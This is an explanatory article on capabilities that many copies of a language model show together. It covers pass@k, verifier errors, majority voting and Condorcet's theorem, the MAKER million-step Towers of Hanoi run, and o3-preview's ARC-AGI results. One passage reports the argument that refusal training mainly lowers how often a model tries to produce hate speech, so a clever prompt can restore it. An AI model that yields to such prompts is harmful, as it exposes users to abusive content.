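# Capabilities that many AI instances show together and no single instance shows alone

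## What is one instance of a model, and when can it be said to have a capability?

A large language model is a program that produces text, and people often run many copies of it at the same time. A group of copies can succeed at a task on which a single copy usually fails. In one recorded case, a model made eleven separate attempts at the same research-level problem in arithmetic geometry, under identical conditions, and only one attempt gave the right answer. Someone who saw only one of the failed attempts would have said that the model could not solve the problem, but would have changed their mind after seeing all eleven.

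Bartosz Naskręcki reports the case in *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*. He wrote the problem himself and used an AI coding tool to help write the analysis. He does not name the model, but *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* very probably describes the same runs. That article is by Epoch AI, the research institute behind FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ten extra times on the hardest tier, and one run solved a problem of Naskręcki's that no model had solved before.

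### From weights to a team of copies

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called its weights, until it predicts text well. The weights stay fixed once training ends, and all eleven attempts used the same ones.

The program reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words: "forgery" might become "forg" and "ery". From the list of tokens so far, the weights yield a score z for every token in the vocabulary. The software around the weights turns the scores into probabilities, usually with the formula

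p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the temperature T is a setting that sharpens or flattens the odds. It then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the list and starts again. This drawing is sampling. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, then at T = 1 the software picks the top one about 67% of the time, and at T = 0.5 about 87% of the time.

Two runs of the same weights on the same question can differ because the model samples each token. If the most likely token has a 99% chance at every step, a run will follow the most likely path for 100 tokens only about 37% of the time, and each departure changes the probabilities of everything after it. Naskręcki's runs each used more than 100,000 tokens of reasoning, so they had many more chances to diverge.

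An instance is one such run with its own context window, which is the text the model takes into account when it picks the next token. That text consists of the question, any instructions and whatever the run has written so far, up to a maximum length. Two browser tabs open on the same chatbot are normally two instances, with the same weights but separate text. The eleven attempts had no memory of one another either. Sampling made their steps vary, but all of them began with the same three sub-steps, and the three that ended in a numerical guess overshot the true value by nearly the same margin, between 6.4% and 6.8%.

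Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reasoning-effort setting controls how much they may write. The GPT-5.4 runs were set to "xhigh". Reasoning effort is one part of the inference budget, which is everything the operator allows a system to use at run time, including tokens, attempts, hours and money.

An instance works as an agent when it proceeds in steps, uses tools and acts on what they return. For example, it might write a short program to count solutions for small cases, run it, read the output and then correct its formula. The scaffold, which many sources call the "harness", is the software that makes this possible. It consists of the prompts, the tools, the memory and the loop that feeds results back in. A configuration is the combination of weights, scaffold and inference budget that someone actually runs. GPT-5 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, solved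 six of the 48 Tier 4 problems through OpenAI's web application and six through Epoch's own scaffold, for a total of eight different problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The runs differed in both scaffold and sampling, so this comparison alone can't show which caused the difference.

Orchestration is the part of a scaffold that starts several instances, divides work among them and combines their output. For example, a program might have one instance write code and another test it. Naskręcki's case involved almost no orchestration, because someone started the same run eleven times and compared the answers.

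Even that comparison needed a verifier, meaning anything that scores or checks an attempt. The verifier there was the known answer to the problem. The correct run could not have verified itself, because it presented its result as a best guess and added "I'm not fully confident", and the failed runs expressed just as much doubt. When nobody knows the answer in advance, a proof checker can be the verifier. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, collects 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. It counts a conjecture as solved only if the AI system proves or disproves it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

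### What happened in a run and what the system could do

A system's performance is what it did in particular runs, and its capability is what it could do, including in runs nobody made. Epoch AI's Erdős benchmark measures performance. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with $300 and 72 hours of working time. Epoch lists solutions it obtains with a larger budget or a different agent configuration separately and doesn't count them toward the model's score. GPT-6 Astra's 3% therefore describes one attempt per problem within those limits, and a hundred attempts per problem might give a different score.

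*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) gives the best-developed account of capability as distinct from performance. Its example is Kevin, who can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. He may get some wrong in a badly lit room without having lost that ability. If he had instead memorised the labels of the vases on the table, he would get every one right without being able to detect forgeries.

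Their proposal, roughly, is that a model can do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". More exactly, there must be some set of background conditions (a prompt, a sampling method and so on) under which the following holds reliably across questions of the relevant kind: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at doing X, then the output succeeds at X.

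Harding and Sharadin offer a behavioural test for whether a model is "trying" to do a task, a term that here implies no will or intention. If a model that answers 57 to 23 + 34 is trying to add, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the question is rephrased as "what is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question fails the first half of the test, so its correct answer is no evidence that it can add. An evaluator discards such outputs and measures how often the rest succeed.

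Harding and Sharadin's test separates how often a model tries to do something from how well it does when it tries, which a plain success rate combines. Companies often train a model on human ratings of its output so that it declines harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that such training mostly lowers how often the model tries to produce hate speech, for example, and does not change how well it does when it tries, which is why a clever prompt can bring the behaviour back. They concede that the test looks only at behaviour, and that for a task such as translation almost any change to the input is relevant, which leaves almost nothing to vary harmlessly. Accounts that define ability by what happens when someone tries also face old counterexamples in philosophy, such as the person who could dance if trying did not make her nervous.

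The account works well enough for one model answering one question at a time. When many copies are at work, an evaluator also has to decide what "reliably", "try" and "it" mean.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

One success in eleven is not reliable by any ordinary standard. Repetition changes the picture, though. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

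1 − (1 − p)^k

If p = 1/11 and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 65% for eleven attempts, 95% for 32 and 99% for fifty. Running fifty copies and having a verifier pick out the correct answer would then reliably solve the problem, even though each run is unreliable. The estimate of p is very rough, because the 95% confidence interval for one success in eleven runs from 0.2% to 41%. The case also attracted attention because a run succeeded, so 1/11 is more likely to be too high than too low.

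Researchers set different thresholds for how often a model must succeed at a task to count as capable of it. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) defines accuracy as the chance of success in a single attempt, and says a model has a capability if its chance of generating a correct answer is above a cut-off somewhere between 0.1% and 1%. By this definition, a model with a 9% success rate has the capability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) is stricter and requires the probability of success to exceed zero by a definite margin, to exclude lucky guesses. It treats a model as lacking the capability if it fails all of 128 attempts, since that result is compatible with a true success rate of at most about 2.3%.

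Some cut-off is necessary, and Harding and Sharadin show why with an imaginary program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has a tiny chance of producing any text, including a proof of any provable theorem, but nobody would say it has mathematical ability. The right cut-off depends on the capability. For harmful output, they note, a single success may be cause for concern.

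An average pass rate doesn't distinguish tasks that a system cannot do from tasks that it does occasionally. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) separates them by reporting a floor, the share of tasks solved on every attempt, and a ceiling, the share solved on at least one. If a model attempts ten tasks four times each and solves six every time and the other four never, its pass rate, floor and ceiling are all 60%. Another model might solve nine of the tasks on some attempts but none on all four. With 24 successes in 40 attempts, its pass rate would also be 60%, but its floor would be zero and its ceiling 90%. Running more copies with a good verifier would help the second model a great deal but would not help the first.

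Running a model many more times on a problem it has failed does not always produce a success. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025), Greg Burnham of Epoch AI took ten problems that GPT-5 had failed in every earlier run and ran the model 100 more times on each, for a total of 132 runs per problem. It solved none of them. This result covers one 2025 model on ten problems, and later models have done better on FrontierMath.

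### Which runs count as trying?

Six of Naskręcki's eleven runs submitted a program that would compute the answer, three submitted a number extrapolated from small cases, and two submitted zero. An evaluator who follows Harding and Sharadin has to decide which of these runs attempted the problem. The two that submitted zero made a conceptual error, so they seem to have tried and failed. The three that extrapolated are harder to classify, since guessing from a pattern may be something other than computing the sum. If only the six programs count as attempts, the success rate rises from one in eleven to one in six, though the model is the same.

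Teams make this harder, because an instance that only checks one step of a proof is not trying to prove the theorem, and neither is the instance that assigns the work. One can instead apply the behavioural test to the team's final output, by changing the theorem and seeing whether the proof changes with it. This measures whether the team as a whole is directed at the task. Harding and Sharadin leave open which test suits systems that contain language models as parts.

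### A score needs a theory

A success rate does not translate directly into a capability. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the foundations of AI evaluation, argue that a benchmark score is evidence of capability only under some theory of what it means to be capable, and that most evaluators never state theirs. Evaluators usually assume classical test theory, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error, so averaging over questions recovers the ability. Item response theory instead gives each question its own difficulty, and success on a hard question raises the estimate of ability more. Cognitive diagnostic models break ability into separate skills and allow for lucky guesses and for slips, where the test-taker has the skills but still answers wrongly.

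Jo and Wilson applied such theories to seven openly available language models on eight tasks, with several phrasings of each question. The rankings mostly agreed. But one model had the same accuracy on two tasks and received a lower ability estimate on one of them because its questions were easier.

The theories also give different results for Naskręcki's problem. A plain average gives 9%. Item response theory would give the single success much more weight, since no earlier model had solved the problem. A skills theorist would look at the seven steps of the official solution, all of which the answer requires. The ten failed runs together completed four of these steps, but none fully worked out any of the other three. So the successful run did more than combine steps the others had found, and the theorist could doubt that the failures were mere slips.

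Classical test theory also assumes that errors average out, and Jo and Wilson argue that the errors of AI systems often do not, because they shift systematically with phrasing, settings and context. The three guesses that all overshot by more than 6% look like such an error, and averaging them would not have removed it. In their own experiments, Jo and Wilson always ran the model without reasoning or best-of-n (drawing n attempts and keeping the one a verifier rates highest), so their estimates describe single plain runs. Estimating what a group can do requires running the model differently and reporting how it was run.

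### What "it" refers to

In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) have evaluators describe the subject of a capability claim in two parts, what the system is (its architecture, weights and version) and the context in which it operates (its settings, tools and inference budget). Harding and Sharadin define the model as its architecture and weights alone and treat everything else, including the scaffold, as background conditions. Their definition requires only that some suitable background conditions exist. A scaffold that starts fifty copies and keeps the answer a verifier accepts might count as a suitable condition, and if it does, the weights have the ability.

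Harding and Sharadin would, however, treat a feature of the scaffold as part of the model if evaluators held it fixed across all evaluations. Where the scaffold chains many model calls together in complex ways, they think it appropriate to speak of a new model. They regard the boundary of a model as largely a matter of convention, and think evaluators should draw it wherever it serves their purposes. So on one convention GPT-5.4 could solve Naskręcki's problem all along, while on another the capability belonged to a larger system made up of many instances of GPT-5.4 and a verifier.

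A capability that many copies show together could belong to any of three things. It may belong to the weights, since every copy runs on the same ones and running many copies may only bring out what training put there. It may belong to the group of instances, if the group does something that none of its members does. Or it may belong to the orchestration, if the same instances succeed under one design and fail under another.

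## How do voting and picking the best attempt raise a score?

Copies of a model can raise a score without communicating. In selection, the software draws several attempts and a verifier picks one, which works only if at least one attempt is right and the verifier recognises it. In aggregation, usually a vote, the software returns the most common answer. Voting needs no verifier, but the right answer has to appear more often than any wrong one. Only one of the eleven submissions to Naskręcki's problem was correct. Someone who knew the answer could have picked it out, but a vote would have missed it because two runs submitted the same wrong answer, zero.

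### Drawing more attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 5% and k = 32, the chance that all fail is 0.95^32, or about 19%, so pass@32 is about 81%. The model itself has not improved, and its 32nd attempt is still 95% likely to fail. The formula also holds when a whole team makes each attempt.

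An evaluator doesn't know p and has to estimate pass@k from N attempts, of which c were right. The usual estimate is the chance that k attempts picked at random from those N include at least one right one:

1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N. For one success in eleven and k = 5, this gives 45%. Simply putting p = 1/11 into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 38%, which is too low on average.

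Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how much repeated attempts helped the models of that time. They drew up to 10,000 attempts per problem and reported coverage, the share of problems with at least one right attempt. On a set of competitive programming problems, the coverage of Google's small Gemma-2B model rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Repetition could also be cheap. Five attempts per bug from the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the bugs for about $11 in total, while one attempt per bug from Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

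The 56% depends on a very good verifier, because the same tests picked out the successful attempts and decided the score. Someone fixing a new bug may not have a test that recognises the right fix. In some cases, there were also no correct attempts to pick from. Every model in the Pythia family, which was trained on less code, scored zero on the programming problems even after 10,000 attempts.

### Why the gains slow down

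Brown and colleagues found that coverage often followed a smooth curve, which Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, write as

−log(average pass@k) ≈ a · k^(−b)

with constants a and b that depend on the model and the benchmark. Once most problems have fallen, the left side is roughly the share still unsolved. Under this power law, every doubling of the number of attempts cuts the unsolved share by about the same factor.

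That is much slower than the formula for a single problem predicts. If p is 5%, each extra attempt cuts the remaining chance of failure by 5%, so that chance should shrink exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues checked 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, and found that each problem did behave this way. Only the average across problems falls slowly, because the problems vary in difficulty.

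Suppose the success rates of the problems in a benchmark are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average is 50%, and the share still unsolved after k attempts is the integral of (1 − p)^k, which equals 1/(k + 1). After nine attempts, 10% of the problems remain. If every problem had a success rate of exactly 50%, only 0.2% would remain. The easy problems are solved early, so later attempts mostly go to problems the model hardly ever solves. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the unsolved share follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(b − 1). The exponent therefore depends on the mix of problems as much as on the model.

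Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model from 2024, solves an average problem from the same MATH sample 27% of the time. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), ten attempts would reach 96% coverage if all the problems were equally hard, but the measured success rates give 61% because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

### What a verifier's mistakes cost

Suppose the verifier now makes mistakes, accepting 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, and the software submits one of the accepted answers at random. If p = 5%, then 4.5% of all attempts are right and accepted (0.05 × 0.90), and 4.75% are wrong and accepted (0.95 × 0.05). About 49% of the accepted answers (4.5 out of 9.25) are therefore right, and drawing more attempts doesn't change that proportion.

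Iyengar derives the exact chance of submitting a right answer after N attempts. If a is the share of attempts that are right and accepted, and s is the share accepted in total, it is

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the verifier's precision, which caps the score. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one attempt, which approaches 1 as the number of attempts grows.

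| Attempts | At least one is right | The submitted answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 30% |
| 32 | 81% | 46% |
| 100 | 99% | 49% |

Accepting wrong answers lowers the ceiling much more here than rejecting right ones. A verifier that accepted every right answer would raise the ceiling only from 49% to 51%. One that accepted 1% of wrong answers instead of 5% would raise it to 83%, or to 72% if it also rejected half of the right answers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) similarly argues that, with large numbers of samples, a verifier can miss right answers as long as those it accepts are reliably right.

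The ceiling also falls as problems get harder. With p = 1% and the original verifier, only 15% of the accepted answers are right. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found this pattern in mathematical reasoning, where the more attempts a model needed to pass the verifier, the more often the pass was false. So if a large group of copies seems to have solved an extremely difficult problem after thousands of failures, a loose verifier may have accepted a wrong answer.

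In a small experiment, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured how much verifier errors lower the score. It used 512 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark, with 32 answers to each from a model of about a billion parameters, and applied verifiers of different quality to the same answers. A perfect verifier scored 77%, which equals pass@32. Flipping 10% of its verdicts at random lowered the score to 53%, and flipping 30% lowered it to 29%. Flipping 50% made the verdicts random, and the score was 21%, about the same as with no selection. A verifier that checked only the format of the answer also scored 21%.

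Asking several verifiers doesn't necessarily help. If a language-model judge accepts a wrong answer three times in four, the majority of three calls will accept it 84% of the time. Voting can do little for a right answer that nearly every call already accepts. Iyengar shows that majority voting among judges lowers the ceiling on the score whenever it raises the rate of false acceptances by a larger factor than the rate of true ones. Real judges met that condition on a set of 500 MATH problems, where at least six of eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. They did not meet it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

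Unit tests are sometimes wrong too. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that gave different results on the same code. For 35 of 122 programming problems, they found that the tests rejected some solutions the dataset listed as correct. A proof checker such as Lean has almost no such errors, so selection works best in formal mathematics. Where no tool can check the answer, people often use voting.

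### Condorcet's theorem

The mathematics of voting goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. In the theorem, a group chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct, and each voter is right with probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, a larger group is more likely to be right, and its chance approaches 1 as the group grows. If p is below one half, a larger group is more likely to be wrong, so the best group size is one.

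With eleven voters, the majority is right when at least six are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(11, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(11 − i), for i from 6 to 11

If each voter is right with probability p = 60%, a majority of eleven voters is right 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time. At p = 40%, a majority of eleven is right only 25% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy when each voter is wrong more often than right.

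Most questions put to a language model have more than two possible answers, so voting can pick the right one even when p is well below one half. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and spreads the other 70% evenly over ten wrong answers, the right answer will win a large enough vote. But if 40% of its attempts give the same wrong answer, that answer will win instead.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had a model write out its reasoning 40 times for each question and took the most common final answer. They expected correct lines of reasoning to reach the same answer and faulty ones to reach different answers. On GSM8K, Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5% when it wrote one solution, always choosing the most likely token, and 74.4% with the vote. Weighting each answer by the probability the model assigned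 to it did no better than a plain count. The method needs answers that can match one another, such as numbers or multiple-choice options, so it doesn't directly apply to an essay or a proof.

### Why copies of one model fail together

Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that the jury theorem's two premises, that voters are competent and that they are independent, are in fundamental tension. Voting among samples from one language model shows this tension. On a given question the samples are independent, because each run draws its own tokens. But they all come from the same weights, and on some questions those weights make a particular wrong answer the most likely one, so the voters are not competent there. Averaged over all questions, the voters may be competent, but they are not independent, because their errors cluster on the same questions.

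Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on two-option questions. Condorcet's formula predicts that a majority of eleven votes will be right 75% of the time. But suppose 60% of the questions are easy and the model gets them right 90% of the time, while the other 40% are hard and it gets them right 15% of the time. The vote is then almost always right on the easy questions and almost always wrong on the hard ones, so it scores 60%, the same as a single copy, and more votes would not help. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) states formally that the accuracy of voting converges to the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

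Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of voters. If any two votes have a correlation of ρ, then N votes carry about as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In the example ρ is 0.56, so eleven votes are worth 1.7 independent votes, and even a million would be worth fewer than two. Real panels can be nearly as redundant, as *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports in its title for a panel of language-model judges.

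Dietrich and Spiekermann think the theorem's famous conclusion, that huge groups are infallible, comes from unjustified premises, but they defend the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable. For copies of one model, the evidence supports this claim mainly when the model is fairly weak and its errors differ from one attempt to the next. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that frontier models gave the same answer in all five samples on 89–97% of questions from the American law school admission test. When they were wrong, they usually chose the same wrong answer all five times. Voting corrected GPT-5's answer on only 18 of 1,037 questions. Small models gave the same answer all five times on only 35–45% of questions, and voting raised their scores by 3.9 to 4.9 percentage points. Even so, for one small model, voting turned 58 right answers wrong while correcting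 98.

Voting does even worse on hard problems. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared one sample with a vote of 64 for small models on difficult science questions, and the vote lowered accuracy on most of the problems. Neither the level of agreement in a few samples nor the model's uncertainty about its next token predicted which problems were safe to vote on. Voting may also help less when a model writes out its reasoning. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) ran the same models with and without a reasoning stage, and a vote of eight appeared to help about three times as much without it. So the large gains of 2022 are a poor guide to how much voting helps a current frontier model.

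In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested using different models as a remedy, on seven benchmarks with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Adding identical agents stopped raising the score beyond about four. Sixteen identical agents scored 65.3% by voting, while two agents with different models and different personas, such as "expert mathematician", scored 67.7%. Larger mixed groups reached 76.9%.

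Nearly all of that advantage depended on mixing models. Personas alone lifted the best voting score from 65.5% to only 66.0%, whereas different models without personas reached 71.5%. Yang and colleagues also propose estimating how many distinct lines of reasoning a group produces from how similar the agents' texts are. But agents can write differently and still make the same mistakes. On a set of school science questions, personas raised this measure more than mixing models did, yet improved accuracy by only 0.2 points, against 2.5 for mixing models.

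One weakness of the comparison is that the baseline for identical agents is an average over the three models, so a mixture can beat it without beating the strongest of the three. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for example, a vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A perfect verifier could have scored 98.4% by choosing from the same answers.

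Brown and colleagues saw an even wider gap for copies of a single model. As the number of samples per problem rose from 100 to 10,000, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, while the biggest gain from voting or from a reward model (a model trained to score answers) was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Most problems had a right answer among the samples, but it was too rare to win a vote and the reward model failed to pick it out.

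### A million steps without an error

Voting helps most when a task consists of many small steps that a model nearly always gets right. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Leading models of 2025, working without tools in one long answer, could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, which takes at most 63 moves, but their success rate fell to zero as disks were added.

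Most of the collapse comes from small error rates compounding over many moves. A model that errs once in a thousand moves has a 37% chance of completing a thousand moves without error, but only about a 1 in 10^456 chance of completing 1,048,575. To have a 90% chance of completing that many, it would need to err no more than about once in ten million moves. A long run also fills the context window with old moves, which tends to make later moves less reliable.

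The system that Meyerson and colleagues built, called MAKER, gives every move to a fresh instance of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. The instance receives the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and it returns the next move and the new position. Several instances answer the same step, and the software keeps sampling until one answer is ahead of every other by k votes. If an instance is right with probability p and all the wrong votes go to a single rival, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

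p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p = 99.9% and a required lead of k = 3, a step fails about once in a billion, so the whole solution has a 99.9% chance of being perfect. With p = 99%, a lead of three gives only a 34% chance, but a lead of four gives 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs just a few more votes per step.

The votes have to be on small steps. If each instance had to produce all 10,000 moves and made an error once in a thousand moves, only about one sample in 22,000 would be free of errors. The software would typically need tens of thousands of samples to get even two correct ones that agree. When the task is split into single moves, each vote is far more likely to be right than wrong, so by Condorcet's theorem adding votes makes the majority more reliable.

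MAKER solved the 20-disk puzzle with no errors in the final sequence. Correlated errors were again the weak point. A model that always gets one benchmark question wrong loses one point, but here a single step on which the model favored a wrong answer could have made the whole solution fail. A few steps had unusually high error rates for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of sampling. To reduce the problem, the software discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. When the software instead repaired badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps.

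Much of this success came from the designers, who wrote the strategy into every prompt, made each step a single move and chose what information to pass from one instance to the next. They also set the voting rule and the conditions for discarding an answer. Before the full run, they measured several models' error rates on sampled steps with known answers, and used the results to choose the model and the size of the voting lead. The model had to apply a written rule to one position, with errors rare and scattered enough for voting to remove. It did not have to work out how to solve the puzzle, although Meyerson and colleagues note that models asked for a strategy most often suggest the one in the prompts.

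Meyerson and colleagues call the result a "multi-agent advantage", a solution to a problem that no single-agent system can solve. That holds for an agent that has to write out every move itself. But they acknowledge that a short conventional program also solves the Towers of Hanoi, and an agent that can run code could write one. They were testing whether models can carry out a known plan over a very long series of moves, and they leave finding the plan as an open problem. In their preliminary method for finding one, some agents propose ways to split a task and others vote on the proposals. It gave promising results on multiplying long numbers, though the right way to split that problem is also well known.

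## How many capability levels does one set of weights have?

Voting and best-of-n use more of the inference budget by running more instances. An operator can also let a single instance work longer by raising its reasoning effort or token limit. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, distinguishes these two uses of a budget. Ten million tokens could go to one long attempt, which leaves room to explore and fix mistakes (serial spending), or to ten separate attempts of one million tokens each, which gives more chances to succeed (parallel spending). Either way, the score changes with the budget, so testing at several budgets gives a curve.

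### o3-preview on ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and in every pair the same hidden rule turns one grid into the other. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the nonprofit that runs the test, the puzzles require only "core knowledge", which children typically acquire before the age of four. Language models still did very badly for years, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024.

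In December 2024 OpenAI let ARC Prize test an unreleased model, now known as o3-preview. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the results on 100 "semi-private" tasks, which it keeps unpublished to check whether a model has memorised the public ones. OpenAI asked for two runs, one with 6 samples per task and one with 1,024.

| | 6 samples per task | 1,024 samples per task |
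|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens for all 100 tasks | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Tokens per sample | about 55,800 | about 55,700 |
| Time per task | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Estimated cost per task | $27 | $4,560 |

The average sample was about 55,800 tokens long in the smaller run, which used 33.5 million tokens for 600 samples (six on each of 100 tasks). It was almost the same length in the larger run, which used 5.7 billion tokens for 102,400 samples. The larger run used about 170 times as many tokens because it had about 170 times as many samples, but it took only eleven times as long, so the system must have produced many of the samples at the same time.

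Going from 6 samples to 1,024 is a little more than seven doublings, and each doubling added about 1.6 percentage points on average to the share of tasks solved. The share of unsolved tasks roughly halved, from 24.3% to 12.5%. Each additional solved task cost about $38,000, while ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task.

OpenAI has not published how the system turned 1,024 samples into one answer, and the explanation of the gain depends on that method. If a perfect verifier picked the answer, a 95% chance of solving a task would require each sample to succeed about 39% of the time with 6 samples, but only about 0.3% of the time with 1,024. The extra points would then come from tasks that the model almost never solves in a single attempt.

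If the system took a vote instead, the extra points would come from tasks where the right answer was already the most common one. Suppose 40% of samples give the right answer, 30% give one wrong answer, and the rest are spread over many other answers. In a vote of six, the right answer gets more votes than that wrong answer only 52% of the time, but in a vote of 1,024 it wins almost every time.

ARC Prize speculated that o3-preview searched through many possible lines of reasoning, with some kind of evaluator model steering the search. If so, the samples may not have been independent attempts. ARC Prize also saw a weakness in such a design. A program that expresses a rule can be tested by running it on the example grids, but a rule written in English cannot, so the evaluator has to judge it and might judge badly on unfamiliar puzzles.

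OpenAI also told ARC Prize that it had trained the model on 75% of the public training tasks. Those tasks exist to show solvers the format and teach the core knowledge. They do not include the 100 semi-private tasks, so the training did not leak the answers. But ARC Prize had not tested a version trained without them, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much of the score came from this training.

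### Why the cost estimates changed

The estimated cost of the two runs has changed several times because OpenAI had set no price for o3-preview and ARC Prize had to use another model's price. In March 2025 it used the price of o1-pro, another OpenAI reasoning model, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the next version of the test, put the runs at $200 and $20,000 per task. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o3-pro, which was $80 per million tokens. At that price, the smaller run, which used 335,000 tokens per task, cost about $27 per task.

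The price used could decide whether a result qualified for ARC Prize's public leaderboard, which accepts only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. The 6-sample run on 100 tasks would have cost $20,000 at $200 per task, but only $2,700 at $27 per task. The number of tokens is a steadier measure of a run's usage, though it doesn't account for one model's tokens needing more computing than another's.

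### The o3 that OpenAI released

The model that OpenAI released as o3 in April 2025 scored much lower. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports 41% on the same semi-private set at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort the model answered only 37 of the 100 tasks, and on most of the others it failed to respond or ran out of time. It got 82% of those 37 right, but ARC Prize left the result off the leaderboard because the model had tended to finish the easier tasks. Counting the missing answers as wrong would give about 30%, less than the score at low effort.

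The scores of 41%, 53%, 75.7% and 87.5% don't form one curve because they come from different models. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the one tested in December. The released model accepted images as input and used less computing at run time. OpenAI had adapted it for chat and other products and had not trained it directly on ARC-AGI tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* adds that the released model was smaller. Because the weights, training data and budget all changed, the comparison can't show how much of the drop came from each. The labels also changed meaning. In the December results, "low" means 6 samples per task, while in April it means a setting that makes the model reason briefly.

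ARC-AGI-1 no longer separates the strongest models. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% at both high and max effort in July 2026. On ARC-AGI-2, where the released o3 had scored below 3%, Opus 5 scored 88.3% at high effort and 90.4% at max. ARC Prize now plots a model's scores at different reasoning levels as a connected line against cost, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that these lines typically flatten as the model reasons for longer. For ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of the test, ARC Prize also has to specify which of two scaffolds produced a score.

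### Effort curves in 2026

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a test that measures the effect of reasoning effort separately from the effect of extra attempts. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 programming tasks and the criteria a change would have to meet before they accepted it. A solution scores zero if it fails any essential criterion, and otherwise earns points for the criteria it meets. Each model makes five attempts at every reasoning effort it offers. The score for an effort level is the average of the five, so a lucky attempt counts for only a fifth of the result.

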